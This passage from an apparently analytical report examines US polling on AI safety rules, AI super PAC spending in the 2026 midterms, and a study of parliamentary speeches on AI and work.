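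The question made the rules easy to support. It combined safety with data security, which appeals to people who have never thought about dangerous models. It also referred to "maintaining" rules, although the United States had no general federal law on AI safety. Some people who would keep an existing rule might hesitate to create a new one.

In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% wanted both an American lead and rules that might slow American companies down. They may have thought the country could have both, so a question that makes them choose between the two is more informative.

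In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if they "potentially" gave China the lead in AI. Because of the word "potentially", a voter could have chosen stricter rules while doubting that China would take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. A majority had also chosen stricter rules in March 2025, when the stated drawback was that American companies would be less competitive globally.

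Voters seem less willing to trade safety for innovation. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026), 80% of voters said regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% said the reverse. The wording probably raised the 80% figure, since few people would say they oppose the public interest.

The gap between age groups was larger than the gap between parties. Among voters under 30, 66% put protection first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 or over. Younger people use AI more, which might make them keener on innovation, but they aren't especially hopeful about AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 70% of all Americans.

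People also rated innovation below human control of AI when they didn't have to choose between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Most also rated economic growth highly, so asking people to choose between safety rules and growth would probably be a harder test of support for the rules than any of these questions.

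### Costs that people would feel themselves

Few of these questions involve a personal loss. Slower development or a Chinese lead might eventually affect every household, but respondents can accept either without picturing any loss of their own. None of the questions involves a treatment the respondent needs arriving two years late, or an AI tool they use at work costing twice as much.

Many people would see a delayed treatment as a real loss. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 59% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in medical advances, though Americans were much more pessimistic about its effect on education.

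Attitudes to AI development change when the costs are local. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report which found that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home. Support for safety rules might similarly shrink if the rules delayed something people were waiting for.

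Support for AI safety rules would have to fall a lot to lose its majority. If 80% of people support a rule, a personal cost would have to make three of every eight supporters drop their support before it fell to 50%. And in 2020, most Americans worried more about a rushed COVID-19 vaccine than a slow one, even though many of them stood to benefit from a vaccine.

Some people would also lose more than others from a delay. In the 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59% of those with incomes below $50,000 expected more harm than good. If these expectations are right, richer households would lose more. They would also find it easier to get politicians to listen.

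### Slowing AI without stopping it

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The same person can be hopeful about AI and suspicious of the companies behind it. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI for. Of those asked, 71% said yes to scientific and medical advances and 78% said yes to giving the companies themselves more power, so at least 49% must have said yes to both.

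This combination could explain why people want AI slowed but not stopped. In the invented example, people with very small gains preferred a ban and people with moderate gains preferred the rule. A person who hopes for new medicines loses that hope under a permanent ban, but only has to wait longer under a testing law. If people reason this way, expecting some benefit helps keep them from demanding a halt. But the CBS poll doesn't test that explanation, and "slowing" AI could mean a month of tests or ten years of delay.

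Other polls have found majority support for a temporary stop. In one, by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a safety advocacy group, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many people must have supported both, so they may have been expressing caution more than choosing a policy. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll mostly chose standards when the alternative was a ban.

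### An issue that neither party owns

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports almost the same share saying "too quickly" in February (63%), but the other answers differed. In Pew's survey, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In the AP-NORC survey, nearly everyone gave an opinion and 27% said the pace was about right, so the extra opinions were nearly all "about right" or "too slow". People without a firm view may lean toward leaving AI alone when a pollster presses them for an answer, although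 some people may have changed their minds in the seven months between the surveys.

Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. Among adults, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. President Trump had argued against slowing AI down, and 67% disapproved of how he handled the issue.

A voter who wants AI slowed but trusts neither party has no obvious way to vote for that. A party that won these voters' trust could benefit, since public opinion already favors slowing AI, but it is less certain that it would gain many votes. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 midterm voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. AI came last in Buchanan's ranking of what drove votes. People also don't always act on their opinions. Battiston and colleagues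 found that many more people offered to sign a petition than signed one.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

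The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The two groups clashed most directly in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law.

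The table's figures for New York and South Carolina come from Stan, and those for the other races from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by groups that want lighter rules | Spending by groups that want stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York District 12 (Democratic primary) | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
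| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado District 8 | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama District 2 | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

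Spending more money did not reliably win elections for either side. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future on the New York race, and its candidate, Bores, still lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not keep a supporter of safety rules from winning. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI.

Graham's defeat is the best sign that industry support can hurt a candidate. Rouhandeh (2026) found in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Graham had received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Still, we can't tell from one defeat how many votes the nickname lost her.

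The national results make it harder to tell how much AI affected the vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, and Stan noted that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. By late October, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so their candidates would have done badly even if no voter cared about AI.

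Opposing data centers doesn't seem to have hurt candidates. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line against data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. A CBS News exit poll (2026) found that Ohio voters who opposed data centers in their community favored the Democrat Sherrod Brown for Senate. But Democrats oppose data centers far more than Republicans do, so many of these voters would have chosen Brown anyway.

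Leading the Future was cautious in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a calculation by Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Much of the rest of the network's general election money went to safe seats, where it can't change who wins but can earn the gratitude of someone who will vote on AI bills for years. Election results are therefore a poor measure of what the spending achieved.

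### What politicians propose in parliament

Politicians outside the United States also talk more about promoting AI than restraining it, at least when they discuss its effects on work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify 5,317 speeches that connected the technology to work. The model's judgments of relevance matched a human coder's for 97.8% of a sample of 538 speeches.

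They sorted the responses that speakers proposed into four types.

| Response | Examples | Share of proposed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Workplace safeguards, moratoriums, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income | 2.3% |

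These percentages cover only the speeches about AI and work, about one in 285 of all the speeches. As Chueri and Törnberg expected, regulation was more common than compensation, by more than nine to one. Politicians have barely begun to discuss how to share AI's gains through payments or shorter hours. The data end before Sanders introduced his wealth fund bill, but one bill in one country would hardly change the totals.

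Parties disagreed most about whether AI was a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI called it a threat to work, and these parties mostly proposed regulating it. Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties mostly called it an opportunity and proposed enabling it. Greens were split between regulating and enabling AI. Social democrats leaned toward enabling it, although they saw threat and opportunity about equally often.

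Radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right, which is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. These workers may support a radical-right party over immigration or national pride even though it promotes the technology that threatens their jobs. If so, a party can favor accelerating that technology without losing voters who would prefer to curb it.

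Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more favorable to enabling AI than opposition parties, after accounting for party family, country and year. Governments have to answer for economic growth, so they have reason to present AI as useful and manageable. A party that promises restrictions in opposition may become less keen on them once it takes office.

### Why policy can favor speed when voters don't

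The speeches do not directly contradict the polls. Enablement includes building infrastructure and helping firms adopt AI, and a voter can want both as well as safety tests. Chueri and Törnberg's regulation category consists largely of what this report calls other curbs, such as robot taxes and limits on workplace surveillance. A speech about testing whether models can help make biological weapons would appear in the data only if it also discussed work.

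Still, the politicians' priorities differ a lot from the public's. Enablement was about two and a half times as common as regulation in the speeches, while Americans in the Gallup survey preferred rules to speed by almost nine to one. The United States was also one of the countries whose politicians most often described AI as an opportunity for workers.

Concentrated gains could help cause this gap. If Olson's theory is right, AI companies will be better organized than the public. They only need legislators to believe that voters won't punish them for delaying or weakening a testing law, and can achieve this without persuading voters that AI needs fewer rules. Concentrated gains could then lead legislatures to favor faster AI development while making ordinary people want more curbs.

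The dispute over state AI laws fits this account. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 57% of Americans opposed using a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI, and 19% supported it. Some may have objected mainly to putting the measure in a military bill. Despite the opposition, Leading the Future kept seeking a national rulebook, and members of Congress drafted their three-year override of state laws.

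Politicians could also favor AI without pressure from companies. They may expect it to create jobs, raise tax revenue or strengthen the military. Chueri and Törnberg did not measure lobbying or donations. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare legislators from the same party and similar districts who received different amounts of money from AI companies. Even then, companies may give to legislators who already agree with them.

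The industry doesn't act as one group either. Anthropic's support for Public First gave safety rules an organized, well-funded backer that the public could not easily have created itself. But that support depends on what one company wants, and the rules it prefers may not be the ones voters would choose.

Organized money influences legislators partly because they fear it. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' influence in Congress came from their reputation for winning, and that their losses in November damaged that reputation. If the same is true of the AI groups, legislators who privately favor safety rules may now feel freer to vote for them.
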